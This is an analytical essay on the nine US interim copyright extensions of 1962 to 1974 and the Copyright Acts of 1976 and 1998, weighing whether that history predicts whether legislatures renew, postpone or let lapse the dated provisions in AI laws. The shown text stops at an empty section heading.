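# Do the Repeated US Copyright Extensions of 1962 to 1998 Predict How AI Regulation Deadlines Move?

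## Copyright terms, expiry dates and the prediction for AI rules

Copyright is the exclusive right to copy, publish, adapt and perform a work, and in the United States it lasts for a limited term that Congress has changed many times. Between 1962 and 1974 Congress passed nine interim extensions, short laws that each kept expiring copyrights alive until a stated date. It then lengthened the copyright term in the Acts of 1976 and 1998. Some laws on artificial intelligence (AI) now expire on a set day unless the legislature renews them, and others start to apply only months or years after enactment. Legislators have already moved several of these dates. Does the copyright record help predict whether legislatures will keep renewing and lengthening temporary AI rules or let them lapse?

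Copyright owners wanted expiry dates moved later because they would lose royalties when their copyrights expired. AI firms mostly face duties with set dates, and they benefit when a duty expires. Any comparison of the two fields therefore needs a record, for each case, of who wanted the date moved and whether it moved earlier or later.

### The copyright term under the 1909 Act

The interim extensions altered terms set by *An Act To amend and consolidate the Acts respecting copyright* (U.S. Congress, 1909), which protected a published work for 28 years from first publication. Anyone entitled to renew the copyright could get another 28 years, called the renewal term, by registering an application during the last year of the first term. For most works, the right to renew belonged to the author, or the author's spouse or children, or failing them the executors or next of kin. For work made for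 hire, it belonged to the employer. Copyright ended after 28 years unless it was renewed, which extended it to 56.

When a copyright ends, the work enters the public domain, which Schrader (1995), in *Proposed U.S. Copyright Term Extension*, defines as the body of unprotected works that the public may use without restriction or payment. Rappaport (1998), in *Copyright Term Extension*, an economic study for the Congressional Research Service, explains that once a book's copyright ends, any publisher can print it, so the former owner can no longer charge for the rights, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of production. He gives the example of the bookseller Barnes & Noble, which printed its own copies of *A Tale of Two Cities* and sold them for $5.98.

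A copyright expires without anyone having to act. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Extension of Copyright Terms* gives the example of a work first copyrighted on 10 April 1923 and renewed on time. Under the 1909 rules, it would have entered the public domain after 10 April 1979. To prevent that, Congress had to pass a new law, which required a majority in both houses and the President's signature (or enough votes to override a veto). Congress did so, and the copyright lasted until the end of 2018.

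An expired copyright is also very hard to restore. As the U.S. Copyright Office explains, the later Acts contain no procedure for restoring a copyright once the work is in the public domain, and the main exception covers certain foreign works whose protection Congress revived in 1996. An owner whose copyright expired a year before Congress lengthened the term would normally have lost it for good, so even a one-year extension was worth lobbying for. A legislature that lets an AI duty lapse, by contrast, can enact it again the following year.

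Congress had lengthened the terms of existing works before 1962. The 1909 Act let owners of existing copyrights claim enough extra time to reach the new total. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the 1998 extension in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003). It traced the practice back to the first federal copyright statute of 1790, which set a term of 14 years renewable for 14 more, and observed that every earlier extension had treated existing and future copyrights alike.

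A sunset clause, which ends a law or duty on a set date unless the legislature renews it, relies on the same default. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. The practical difference is large, because blocking a bill is almost always easier than passing one, and a sunset clause requires supporters to win a vote to keep the law instead of requiring opponents to win one to repeal it.

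However, copyright expiry works somewhat differently from a sunset clause, which ends a whole law on one day. The copyright statute stayed in force while individual copyrights expired at different times, so each year a new group of owners neared the end of their terms. Congress therefore faced continuing requests for more time, which an AI law with a single expiry date does not produce.

### Three kinds of date in AI law

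People speak loosely of AI deadlines being "extended", but the dates in these laws do different jobs:

- The expiry of a duty. The Utah Legislature, in *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), moved the repeal of the state's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act from 1 May 2025 to 1 July 2027.
- The start of a duty. The same Act took effect on 1 May 2024, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* describes its main requirement: in licensed professions such as accountancy and nursing, businesses must disclose that a person is dealing with generative AI and not a human.
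- The expiry of a protection for firms. Utah's code, as the Utah Legislature amended it in 2026, allows agreements under which a firm may use AI despite a law that might impede it, with reduced civil fines during a demonstration period.

Whether moving a date later helps or hurts firms depends on what the date controls. A later expiry for a duty binds them longer. A later start date for a duty, which is a postponement rather than an extension, leaves them free for longer, as with the European Union's delay to its rules on high-risk AI systems. A later expiry for a protection also favours firms. Renewing a federal moratorium, which bans state AI laws for a fixed period, would have this effect. Copyright is a protection that its holders wanted to keep, so its closest AI counterpart is a waiver or a moratorium, not a disclosure rule.

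A single statute can combine restrictions on firms with protections for them. The chapter of Utah's code due for repeal in 2027 includes the agreements that soften the law for firms, so a vote to renew the chapter would also prolong that protection.

### Concentrated and diffuse interests

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation of why a legislature would side with a few thousand copyright owners against everyone who reads books. His dictionary entry *collective action* (Olson 2008), which restates the theory he published in 1965, starts from the observation that a favourable law benefits every member of a group, including those who did nothing to obtain it. A wheat farmer gets the higher price from a tariff whether or not he paid dues to the farm lobby, and his dues alone would hardly have decided whether the tariff passed, so it is sensible for him to let others pay.

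This temptation grows with the size of the group. Suppose a campaign costs *C* and would bring a group of *n* identical members a total gain of *G*. A member who pays for the whole campaign gets back only *G*/*n*, so they will act alone only if *G*/*n* is greater than *C*. Two large firms would each receive half the gain and notice at once if the other stopped contributing, so they have reason to bargain. In a group of a million, each member receives a millionth of the gain, and nobody notices when one stops contributing. Large groups can still organise if they have what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether the individual contributes. Trade unions have made membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer members insurance and journals. Consumers and taxpayers mostly have no such incentives.

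Copyright fits the theory well. Rappaport sampled books, songs and films from 1922 to 1941, estimated what share of them still had commercial life, and multiplied by average royalties. He found that a 20-year extension would be worth roughly $50 million a year to owners by 2002 and $330 million a year by 2017, in 1997 prices. He argued that without the extension, consumers would keep that money through lower prices. Spread over a population of about 270 million, the loss is about 19 cents per person in 2002 and $1.22 in 2017, too little to prompt most people to write to Congress. The royalties went to the owners of the small share of old works that still sold.

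These figures leave out some costs, such as the trouble of tracing owners and the new works that nobody makes from old material. Karjala (2002), in *Judicial Review of Copyright Term Extension Legislation*, called the total cost to the public heavy but incalculable, and described the 1998 Act as a windfall for a relatively small number of owners. He was writing to persuade the Supreme Court to strike down the Act, which it did not do. His account of the lobbying is still useful, partly because it describes a delay. A congressman would not support the extension unless restaurants, bars and shops got a wider exemption from paying for the music they played. Karjala estimated that this delayed the Act by two or three years, during which works from 1920 to 1922 entered the public domain. The delay was caused by a second organised trade, not the general public, and that trade's demand had little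 to do with copyright terms.

Olson's argument plausibly applies to AI duties aimed at the handful of companies that build the most capable models. Each company can measure what such a duty costs it, while the people the duty protects are numerous and mostly unaware of it, so we would expect the companies to be better organised. The argument applies less clearly to duties that fall on every employer or clinic that uses AI software, because those businesses may be nearly as scattered as their customers.

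### Three hypotheses and how each could fail

Several explanations fit the copyright extensions, and they lead to different expectations about AI.

The renewal hypothesis is that temporary rules of any kind tend to be renewed, because officials, budgets and habits grow up around them and renewing a rule is easier than deciding afresh. If so, temporary rules should tend to be renewed whether they help firms or burden them. The hypothesis fails if a large share of temporary rules lapse on schedule, or if rules that protect firms are renewed while rules that impose duties on them lapse.

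According to the interest hypothesis, dates move in the direction that the best-organised affected group wants. The hypothesis fails if a date moves against that group's wishes, or does not move after the group has pressed hard to change it. This test is fair only if researchers identify the group and its wishes beforehand, from testimony, letters and lobbying records. Otherwise they can always call the winner the better organised side, which makes the hypothesis circular. They also cannot assume that firms want every duty removed, since a company may prefer a mild rule it already complies with to a stricter one that might replace it.

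The pending-reform hypothesis is that dates move when the larger measure they were meant to await is not ready. Gersen describes stopgap laws of this type. In the 1980s Congress temporarily protected the medical benefits that bankrupt companies owed their retired workers while it worked out a lasting policy, and in 1988 it made the protection permanent. The hypothesis fails if dates move when no larger measure is pending, or keep moving after the awaited measure is in place.

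The table shows what each hypothesis implies, assuming AI firms are the best-organised group and find the duty burdensome.

| Date | Renewal hypothesis | Interest hypothesis | Pending-reform hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry of a duty on firms | Legislature renews the duty | Duty lapses | Legislature extends it only until the larger measure is ready |
| Start of a duty on firms | No prediction | Start date slips | Start date slips only until the larger measure is ready |
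| Expiry of a protection for firms | Legislature renews the protection | Legislature renews the protection | Legislature extends it only until the larger measure is ready |

The interim copyright extensions fall in the bottom row, and Congress passed them while it was working on a general revision of copyright law. All three hypotheses therefore predict them, so the extensions can't be used to determine which one is correct. The most informative AI cases are in the top row. If a legislature renews a duty that firms have openly asked it to drop, that is evidence for the renewal hypothesis and against the interest hypothesis. If the duty lapses, the reverse is true. Postponed start dates are less informative because firms usually welcome a delay, and legislatures can often justify it by pointing to an unfinished standard or amendment.

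### Ratchets and the choice of precedent

Critics of copyright extension often call it a ratchet, because the changes all go one way and are not reversed. Lessig's *Free Culture* (2004) counts the 1998 Act as the eleventh time in forty years that Congress had extended existing copyrights, which matches the nine interim laws plus the Acts of 1976 and 1998. Rappaport, who was not arguing a case, also found a consistent historical trend towards longer terms. The label fits the length of terms, but some copyrights still expired. Works from the early 1920s entered the public domain in the 1990s. Congress stopped extending terms after 1998 without shortening them, and by 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office was listing everything published before 1930 as public domain.

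An AI rule counts as a ratchet only if the same date or duty moves at least twice in the same direction and no later step reverses the change. A single postponement is not a ratchet, however long it is, and neither is a delay after which the duty takes effect on the new date.

Copyright is also a problematic starting point. People remember its extensions because there were so many, and a precedent chosen because it was extended will make extension look normal. Someone who started from the federal ban on certain assault weapons would expect the opposite. Congress enacted that ban in 1994 with a ten-year limit and let it lapse in 2004, despite proposals to make it permanent and, as Gersen notes, amid lobbying by the National Rifle Association. Gersen looked at temporary laws on taxes, the environment and security and concluded that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination seemed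 to be the norm, though he worked from examples and had no full count. The copyright extensions show that a legislature can extend the same protection repeatedly, but estimating how often legislatures do so would require looking at all temporary laws, including the expired ones that hardly anyone now cites.

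## The nine interim copyright extensions, 1962 to 1974

On 19 September 1962 the President signed a one-sentence joint resolution that extended to the end of 1965 every renewed copyright due to expire before then. Congress passed eight more such laws over the next twelve years, so no renewed copyright expired in the United States between September 1962 and the end of 1976.

The nine extensions added up to fourteen years, but Congress never approved that total in a single vote. When the House Judiciary Committee recommended the ninth law in *Copyright Miscellany* (1974), it listed the previous eight extensions: one of three years, one of two, five of one year each, and another of two. The ninth added two more years.

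| Law | Approved | New expiry date | Time added | Copyrights covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Law 87-668 | 19 September 1962 | 31 December 1965 | Three years | – |
| Public Law 89-142 | 28 August 1965 | 31 December 1967 | Two years | – |
| Public Law 90-141 | 16 November 1967 | 31 December 1968 | One year | 58,000 |
| Public Law 90-416 | 23 July 1968 | 31 December 1969 | One year | – |
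| Public Law 91-147 | 16 December 1969 | 31 December 1970 | One year | 79,700 |
| Public Law 91-555 | 17 December 1970 | 31 December 1971 | One year | 86,800 |
| Public Law 92-170 | 24 November 1971 | 31 December 1972 | One year | 99,500 |
| Public Law 92-566 | 25 October 1972 | 31 December 1974 | Two years | 124,800 |
| Public Law 93-573 | 31 December 1974 | 31 December 1976 | Two years | 153,500 |

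Most of the running totals in the last column come from the Copyright Office or its parent, the Library of Congress. The House Judiciary Committee's *Extending the Duration of Copyright Protection in Certain Cases* (1970) divided the 79,700 copyrights that the first five laws had kept in force into about 56,000 for music, 12,000 for books, 8,000 for periodicals and 2,000 for drama. These figures count copyrights whether or not anyone still bought the work. L. Quincy Mumford, the Librarian of Congress, warned in 1962 that establishing the works' present use and value would take further study. The totals are therefore a better guide to how much stayed out of the public domain than to how much money the owners made.

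### Why Congress suspended the expiries

The first law grew out of a plan to replace the whole 1909 Act. Congress authorised a study of the copyright system in 1955. In July 1961 Abraham Kaminstein, who ran the Copyright Office as Register of Copyrights, submitted his recommendations, which included lengthening the renewal term from 28 years to 48 for both existing and new copyrights. That would have raised the maximum term from 56 years to 76, and later drafts reduced this to 75.

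The recommendation created a problem for the owners of the oldest copyrights. A song from 1907 was due to enter the public domain in 1963. If the new law took until 1965, the song would miss the longer term by two years, and its owner would have almost no chance of getting the copyright back.

Congress dealt with this by suspending expiries while it worked on the revision. The House Judiciary Committee, in *Extending the Duration of Copyright Protection in Certain Cases* (1962), stressed that the resolution lengthened the existing renewal term rather than creating a new one, so contracts covering that term stayed as they were. The committee left to the revision the harder question of how to divide a permanent extension between authors' families and the companies that had bought their rights. Each later law named its predecessors, so a copyright already under one interim extension qualified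 for the next. Copyrights in their first 28 years were not extended, and the time limits for claiming a renewal did not change, as the U.S. Copyright Office (1968) reminded owners.

Kaminstein supported the third law with the example of a work copyrighted in 1907 and renewed in 1935. Its copyright would have expired in 1963, but the first law extended it to the end of 1965 and the second to the end of 1967. The third law, which the Senate Judiciary Committee recommended in *Extending the Duration of Copyright Protection in Certain Cases* (1967), would extend it to the end of 1968. If Congress then passed the revision, the copyright would last 75 years in all and expire in 1982. The U.S. Copyright Office later traced a work of the same age through all nine laws to the end of 1976, and then under the 1976 Act to the end of 1982, the date Kaminstein had predicted. The interim laws supplied 13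 of the 19 extra years.

Copyrights normally expire a few at a time, but a side effect of the interim laws was that all the copyrights they extended were due to expire on the same date. That group kept growing as more renewed copyrights reached the end of their 56 years, at a rate of about 13,000 to 15,000 a year in the mid-1970s. If Congress had done nothing in 1962, works would have entered the public domain month by month, whereas doing nothing in 1974 would have released about 124,000 on one day. The interim laws thus made copyright's staggered expiry much more like a sunset clause, and owners had more to lose from a refusal each time the date came round.

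### The cable television dispute

In 1967 the revision seemed close to passing. The House passed a bill on 11 April by 379 votes to 29, and that October Kaminstein told a House subcommittee that he confidently expected Congress to enact it in 1968. He admitted that without that confidence he might have had misgivings about "going back to the well a third time". Congress did not enact the revision until 1976, mostly because of cable television.

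Cable companies picked up broadcast programmes and sent them by wire to paying subscribers. Copyright owners and the companies disagreed over whether the companies should pay for this. Patry (1994) writes in *Copyright Law and Practice* that the industry was so young in 1961 that Kaminstein's report did not mention it. The 1965 bill made cable systems liable for nearly all retransmissions. The 1966 version exempted some systems, made others fully liable and required the rest to pay a reasonable licence fee. To get the bill through in 1967, the House deleted every reference to cable, which left the Senate to settle the matter.

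Meanwhile, the same question was before the Supreme Court. In January 1968 Senator John McClellan, who chaired the Senate's copyright subcommittee, asked all interested parties to send him their positions and proposed wording by 15 March. They were reluctant while the case was pending and private talks were under way. A lawyer for the owners of most television films told McClellan that his clients would continue not to sue cable companies under certain conditions. Disputes had also arisen over photocopying and the royalty that record makers pay for songs. Senators had received hundreds of letters from people who feared the bill would restrict blind readers or expose home users of tape recorders to lawsuits. The Copyright Office assured McClellan that these fears were unfounded.

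On 17 June 1968 the Court held that certain cable systems owed nothing. Nine days later Paul Berry, the Acting Librarian of Congress, wrote to the House committee that a finding of full liability would have made revising the law urgent, and that the ruling had removed that urgency. Cable companies could now carry programmes without paying, so they had little reason to press for a quick statute that would charge them.

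Patry dates the stall from 1968 to 1972, when Congress held no revision hearings. McClellan's subcommittee approved a bill in December 1969, but the full committee did not act on it. Congress then waited for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to write its own cable rules. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported the FCC chairman's assurance, in *Copyright Protection in Certain Cases* (1971), that the Commission expected to finish before the summer recess. The rules took effect on 31 March 1972, and the Commission resolved the last petitions against them on 16 June. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained in *Copyright Protection in Certain Cases* (1972) that this was too late for that session, and recommended the eighth extension. Hearings resumed in 1973, and the Senate passed a revision bill in September 1974, but the House ran out of time to consider it.

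The stalemate did not concern the length of copyright. According to Patry, the interested parties agreed in 1965 on a term of the author's life plus 50 years for new works, as part of a package with two other disputed points, and kept to it for the remaining eleven years. The stalemate supports the pending-reform hypothesis, because from 1967 onwards the committees could point to a specific unresolved dispute holding up the larger measure. That support is limited because the revision would itself give owners the longer term they wanted.

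### Short deadlines and "last" extensions

The 1962 resolution originally ran to the end of 1967. Its supporters had asked for that date because they expected the revision to take four or five years. Kaminstein worried that a long suspension would slow the revision and suggested two or three years instead. The House committee agreed and moved the date up to the end of 1965. It wanted to allow enough time to remove the remaining obstacles, but not so much that the parties lost their incentive to agree.

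When the House Judiciary Committee recommended the second law in *Extending the Duration of Copyright Protection in Certain Cases* (1965), it concluded that the 1962 extension had not appreciably slowed the revision work. It cited a first revision bill in July 1964, an amended one in February 1965 and hearings about to begin. This is evidence against Kaminstein's fear that an extension would do harm, but it does not show that the shorter deadline helped, since the same bills might have appeared under a 1967 deadline. The committee then granted the two years it had withheld, which moved the expiry to the date the owners had first requested. The owners said their original estimate had been accurate, but it turned out to be nine years too short.

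Later experience is stronger evidence against short deadlines. In 1968 Berry asked for a two-year extension and called a single year "unrealistically short". The House committee instead accepted the one-year text that the Senate Judiciary Committee had recommended in *Copyright Protection in Certain Cases* (1968), on the ground that one year would better preserve the momentum of the revision. Congress added single years again in 1969, 1970 and 1971, while the revision barely moved. The revision began to progress again under the two-year extension of 1972. The longer period probably did not cause this, because the FCC had just issued its rules and, in March 1974, the Supreme Court ruled for the cable companies a second time, which Patry credits with spurring the effort on. But the one-year extensions had plainly failed to break the deadlock.

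The most likely reason is that the people who stood to lose when a deadline passed, authors' families and music publishers, already supported the revision. Cable companies were on one side of the dispute that blocked it, and they lost nothing if songs from the 1910s entered the public domain. A legislature would face the same difficulty if it set an AI duty to expire soon in order to push firms towards a broader law, because firms that dislike the duty could wait for it to end.

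Declaring an extension the last did not prevent another one either. In 1969 the Librarian wrote that it was important that the fifth extension be the last. Congress enacted it that December as *Public Law 91-147* (U.S. Congress, 1969), and a sixth followed a year later. During the House debate on the sixth, on 7 December 1970, Emanuel Celler, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, said he had told senators that he would "under no circumstances" renew the provision again and that they must pass the full revision. "This is the last extension," he said. The President signed a seventh in November 1971, and in September 1972 Celler submitted the House report that recommended an eighth.

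Senators had good reason to doubt the threat. Carrying it out would have permanently ended the copyrights of people who were mostly not responsible for the delay, without harming the cable companies.

### Objections to the extensions

The best-documented opposition came from the Justice Department. In May 1962 Nicholas Katzenbach, the acting Deputy Attorney General, told the House committee that the department strongly opposed the first resolution. He argued that copyrights are a form of monopoly, that 56 years was a fully adequate reward for authors, and that the public had an interest in works reaching the public domain early. He also objected that the resolution rested on a guess that Congress would enact a longer term by the end of 1967. If Congress did not, the resolution would have given extra years to an arbitrary group of owners, and the number of extra years would depend on when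 each copyright happened to expire.

The House Judiciary Committee replied that the Department had overstated the monopoly, since copyright does not stop anyone from creating something similar independently. It added that the public might not gain much when a copyright ends, because witnesses had testified that concert tickets cost no less when the music is in the public domain. That may well be true of concerts, where the price covers far more than the composer's royalty, but it does not carry over well to books, whose prices fall through the competition that Rappaport described. The committee did not directly answer Katzenbach's point about method. Congress did eventually pass the longer term, but only fourteen years after the first extension granted in anticipation of it.

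By December 1974 the Justice Department had changed its position, at least formally, and recommended that the President sign the ninth extension bill. It gave no reasons in its letter. The bill also dealt with record piracy, so the recommendation may be weak evidence of the Department's view of copyright terms.

Representative Robert Kastenmeier, the most persistent critic of the extensions in Congress, had started as a supporter. He led the House subcommittee that handled copyright and submitted the favourable reports on the third, fourth and sixth laws. In 1971 he submitted the report on the seventh but attached a dissent, writing that his earlier support might have been a mistake and that he could find no public interest in the measure. The copyrights at issue were between 56 and 65 years old. Supporters often cited elderly authors who needed the income, but Kastenmeier argued that nearly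 all the owners were now descendants, or people and companies that had bought the rights. The buyers had presumably paid for a renewal term of 28 years, and Congress was giving them 37 or 38. The extra years also could not encourage anyone to write a song that had already been written before the First World War.

Kastenmeier repeated most of this in his 1972 dissent, which Don Edwards, John Conyers and Robert Drinan joined. He added that he and a colleague had promised the House, on behalf of the subcommittee, to support no further extensions, and that it was time to take Celler at his word. He also complained that these bills had become familiar at the end of each session. For example, the House passed the fifth extension on 1 December 1969, a month before the copyrights would have expired, according to IPMall's *Copyright protection, extension*, an entry in an online index of intellectual-property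 laws.

In 1974 Kastenmeier dissented for a third time, in a single paragraph, and again called the extension a windfall at the public domain's expense. Drinan, a former ally, wrote that he supported two more years "as a matter of equity" because the subcommittee had put the revision high on its agenda for the next Congress. He still refused to vote for the bill because of its other provisions. The committee approved it by 21 votes to 7, but the bill combined three separate measures, so we can't tell from the seven votes against it how many members opposed longer copyrights.

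### The arguments in favour

Supporters relied heavily on fairness to families. In 1974 the House committee wrote that about two-thirds of the copyrights covered music and that in most of these cases composers' families or heirs would benefit personally. Kastenmeier had emphasised corporate owners. Neither gave figures for how royalties were divided, although Mumford had advised the committee in 1962 to find out who would receive the money.

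The comparison with other countries was easier to check. Britain, France, Italy and the Scandinavian countries protected works for the author's life plus 50 years. The House committee observed in 1962 that the United States was the only important Western power where a copyright could expire during the author's lifetime. This is a good argument for a longer term in general but a weaker one for the interim laws, because by the 1970s those laws covered works at least 56 years old whose authors, according to Kastenmeier, were nearly all dead.

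In 1971 the House committee adopted most of the Senate Judiciary Committee's text and added a new argument. It wrote that owners had "a real and reasonable expectancy" of keeping their copyrights long enough to benefit from the revision, and that Congress should not defeat that expectation merely because the Senate was slow. Owners may well have expected this, but Congress had created the expectation through the previous six extensions, so by this reasoning every extension strengthens the case for another. In 1965, 1967, 1968, 1970, 1971 and 1972, at least one of the committees also recommended the extension because the considerations behind the earlier ones still applied.

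This is perhaps the best support for the renewal hypothesis in the series. It is unclear how far it applies to AI regulation, because the people who expected the extensions to continue held a valuable right. A firm under a temporary AI duty would not complain that it had counted on the duty continuing, although customers or competitors who had adjusted to the duty might.

Supporters also argued that no work would get more than the 75 years planned for every renewed copyright, because years gained under the interim laws counted towards that total. This limit was weak because, as Katzenbach had already pointed out, the 75-year term was only a proposal. Even so, no work exceeded 75 years under the interim laws. The oldest copyrights that the first law saved dated from September 1906, so they were about 70 years old when the ninth extension ran out. Congress could have kept extending them for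 another five years before any passed 75.

### Who asked for the extensions

The evidence about lobbying varies a good deal from law to law. In its 1962 report, the House committee named one private witness, Helen Sousa Abert, the daughter of the composer John Philip Sousa. She testified that she still received royalties on "The Stars and Stripes Forever", but only from abroad, because the American copyright had expired. Her testimony illustrated the gap between American and foreign terms. It is much weaker evidence of who stood to gain, since the resolution did not revive expired copyrights like the one on that march. The committee listed objections from only two sources, Kaminstein and the Justice Department, both in government. The lack of private objectors on that list is roughly what Olson's theory predicts when the losses fall on a scattered public.

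The evidence for the second law is much better. In April 1965 Dan Lacy wrote to the House subcommittee on behalf of the Coordinating Committee on Copyright Revision. He spoke for fourteen organisations, and a fifteenth joined in a postscript. They included the Authors League of America, the American Book Publishers Council, the Motion Picture Association of America, and the two large societies that license music for performance, ASCAP and BMI. Lacy enclosed a draft resolution that would extend the copyrights to the end of 1967. The House and Senate committees acknowledged that his group had requested the measure, and Congress enacted the date in his draft.

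The owners put the date they wanted in writing before Congress decided, which is the kind of evidence the interest hypothesis needs. They had also won over Kaminstein, the main sceptic, who withheld his support in 1962 because nothing guaranteed that authors or their heirs would share in the benefits of a longer copyright term. He later said that the revision bill had resolved this by 1965, and he backed the second and third extensions.

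Foreign owners appear in the record in 1972. That year the State Department fully endorsed the eighth resolution, although it had declined to comment on the first, ten years earlier, because it affected only domestic copyright. In a letter to Celler, the Department said it had heard from groups representing authors and publishers in the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Spain, Israel, Austria, Switzerland and Denmark, who were afraid of losing valuable American copyrights. This evidence is second-hand, since the Department only summarised the groups' letters. The Department also had its own reason to favour longer terms, which would help the United States join the Berne Convention, one of the two main international copyright treaties.

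### The temporary right in sound recordings

The ninth law also changed the date on another temporary copyright, the limited federal copyright in sound recordings that Congress had created in an Act of 15 October 1971. This right was separate from the copyright in the songs. Trade sources had estimated that pirates were selling more than $100 million of records and tapes a year, while legitimate tape sales came to about $300 million. The revision bill already contained a right of this kind, but the cable dispute had blocked that bill (U.S. Senate, *S. Rep. No. 92-72*, 1971), so Congress dealt with recordings separately.

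The 1971 Act applied to recordings fixed, published and copyrighted on or after 15 February 1972 and before 1 January 1975. A record issued in 1973 would have kept its copyright after 1974, so letting the provision lapse would have denied protection only to later releases. The House committee said it wanted time to consider alternatives before making anything permanent, and it thought the general revision might be in place by 1975.

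Congress reviewed the right before it was due to expire, and nearly everyone it heard from supported continuing it, including the Departments of State, Justice and Commerce, the Register of Copyrights and industry witnesses. The State Department predicted that a lapse could increase piracy, and the United States had joined a treaty that required members to protect one another's recordings. The House Judiciary Committee found no satisfactory alternative and no reason to let the protection end, but it reduced the proposed maximum prison sentences for piracy from three years to one for a first offence and from seven years to two for later ones. The ninth law removed the expiry date over the objections of Drinan, who said Congress had not adequately examined the effects on competition, consumer prices and artistic freedom.

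One Act gave old copyrights two more years but made the temporary recording right permanent, although the same revision bill was due to cover both. The pending-reform hypothesis predicts a short extension in each case. The House committee wrote that protection for recordings could not wait for the revision. The treaty may explain part of the difference. Otherwise the outcome fits the renewal and interest hypotheses better, since Congress made permanent a protection that a well-organised industry wanted to keep.

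### The ninth law at the White House

The record companies kept lobbying after Congress had finished with the bill. On 23 December 1974 the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote to Kenneth Lazarus, an associate counsel to President Ford, on behalf of the Recording Industry Association of America. The letter is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *1974/12/31 S3976 Copyright Legislation* (1974), the White House file on the bill. The firm identified two emergencies, the protection of recordings issued after 31 December and the expiring copyrights of authors and composers, and urged Ford to sign the bill before the end of the year.

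The letter is direct evidence that the industry wanted the bill, but weaker evidence about the term extension. Record companies pay royalties on the songs they record, so they would, if anything, have saved money when old songs entered the public domain. The letter also came too late to explain why Congress acted. Both houses had completed the bill on 19 December, according to the legislative history that the U.S. Copyright Office (1975) published with the Act.

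White House staff handled the bill in a hurry and misread what was at stake. On 26 December the Office of Management and Budget, which forwarded the industry's letter, wrote that two major provisions involved copyright protections due to expire on the 31st. In a memorandum the next day, staff wrote instead of "two of the copyrights in this bill", and the cover note on the file gives "the expiration of two copyrights" as the reason for haste. The House committee's figure was approximately 124,000 works, which the budget office repeated in its main memorandum to Ford, in the same file. The mistake is a sign of how little attention the ninth extension received, but there is no indication that it affected Ford's decision, since every agency that commented on the bill had recommended approval.

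The budget office also made a mistake about the vote, telling Ford that the Senate had passed S. 3976, the bill containing the ninth extension, by 70 to 1. The House committee, Patry's history, and the Copyright Office in both *Copyright Revision Bill Approved by Senate* (U.S. Copyright Office, 1974) and *Copyright Revision Bill Introduced in 94th Congress* (U.S. Copyright Office, 1975) give that as the vote on S. 1361, the general revision bill. The Senate passed both bills on 9 September 1974, which probably explains the confusion. The 70-to-1 vote is therefore evidence of support for the general revision, not for the interim extension.

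Ford had until 4 January 1975 to act on the bill, and he signed it on 31 December 1974. The extension applied only to copyrights still in force on the day of approval, so if he had signed it two days later, about 124,000 works would already have been in the public domain.

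## The Copyright Acts of 1976 and 1998

Congress finished the general revision before the ninth interim extension was due to expire on 31 December 1976, so it did not need a tenth. The resulting Copyright Act of 1976 replaced the 1909 Act. Congress then left the length of copyright unchanged for 22 years, until it passed the Sonny Bono Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998.

The pending-reform hypothesis fits the end of the interim laws well, but it doesn't explain the 1998 Act, which was not a stopgap for a larger reform.

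### How the Acts changed the copyright term

The 1909 Act protected a work for up to 56 years from publication. The 1976 Act instead protected a named author's new work from its creation until 50 years after the author's death, the Berne Convention's standard. The 1998 Act kept this structure and added 20 years to each term.

| Kind of work | 1909 Act | 1976 Act | 1998 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| New work by a named author | 28 years from publication, plus 28 on renewal | Author's life plus 50 years | Author's life plus 70 years |
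| New work made for hire, or by an anonymous or pseudonymous author | 28 years from publication, plus 28 on renewal | 75 years from publication or 100 from creation, whichever ends first | 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first |
| Existing published work, if renewed | 56 years in total | 75 years in total | 95 years in total |

Congress gave existing works a 75-year term in 1976 because that was the average length of a copyright under the life-plus-50 rule, according to the government's brief in *Eldred v. Ashcroft*. Old and new works would therefore have roughly equal protection.

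For most works, the end of compulsory renewal mattered more than any figure in the table. *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998* (Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues, 2002), a brief that 17 economists submitted in the same case, cites a study which found that owners had renewed fewer than 15% of copyrights, so the great majority had ended after 28 years. Renewal worked rather like a sunset clause for each copyright, since protection lapsed unless the owner acted. The 1976 Act abolished renewal for new works. A book that would once have entered the public domain after 28 years now stayed in copyright for the author's life plus 50 years.

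The 1976 Act shortened protection for works that stayed unpublished. State law had protected them indefinitely, but Congress replaced this with the federal terms and guaranteed older manuscripts at least 25 years. An early version of the later extension bill would have added ten years to that minimum. The Senate committee removed the clause in 1996, so owners did not get everything they asked for.

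Congress also had to decide how to divide the added years between authors' families and the companies that had bought their rights, a question it had put off in 1962. The 1976 Act let authors or their heirs cancel an old transfer and take back the copyright for the extra years. The 1998 Act gave those who had missed that chance another five years to do so, starting when a copyright turned 75. Neither right applied to works made for hire, which include most films, so the studios kept the whole extension on those films.

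### Two renewed works and the years between the Acts

The renewed copyright on a song from October 1906 was due to expire in October 1962, a month after the first interim law passed. The interim laws kept it in force until the 1976 Act extended it to the end of 1981, so the song entered the public domain about 19 years later than originally scheduled.

A work from April 1923, the Copyright Office's example, gained twice as much, because the 1976 Act moved its expiry from 1979 to the end of 1998 and the 1998 Act moved it to the end of 2018. President Clinton signed the 1998 Act on 27 October, nine weeks before the copyright would have expired. The Act also gave 20 more years to works published in January 1923, but it did not revive works already in the public domain, which included those published a month earlier.

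Renewed copyrights did expire between the two Acts. On each 1 January from 1982 to 1998, another year's worth of renewed works entered the public domain, covering late 1906 to the end of 1922. These 17 annual releases separated two long freezes, from September 1962 to the end of 1981 and from the end of 1998 to the end of 2018.

The last three of those releases came after senators introduced a bill in March 1995 to add 20 years to the copyright term. Congress was then in much the same position as in 1962, considering a longer term while old copyrights were expiring. In 1962 it suspended the expiries, but in the 1990s it passed no interim law and they continued. If the nine earlier laws had created a habit of renewal, we would expect Congress to have passed another interim extension. One reason it didn't may be that the restaurant owners who were delaying the bill would also have had good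 reason to delay an interim law.

### What twenty more years are worth

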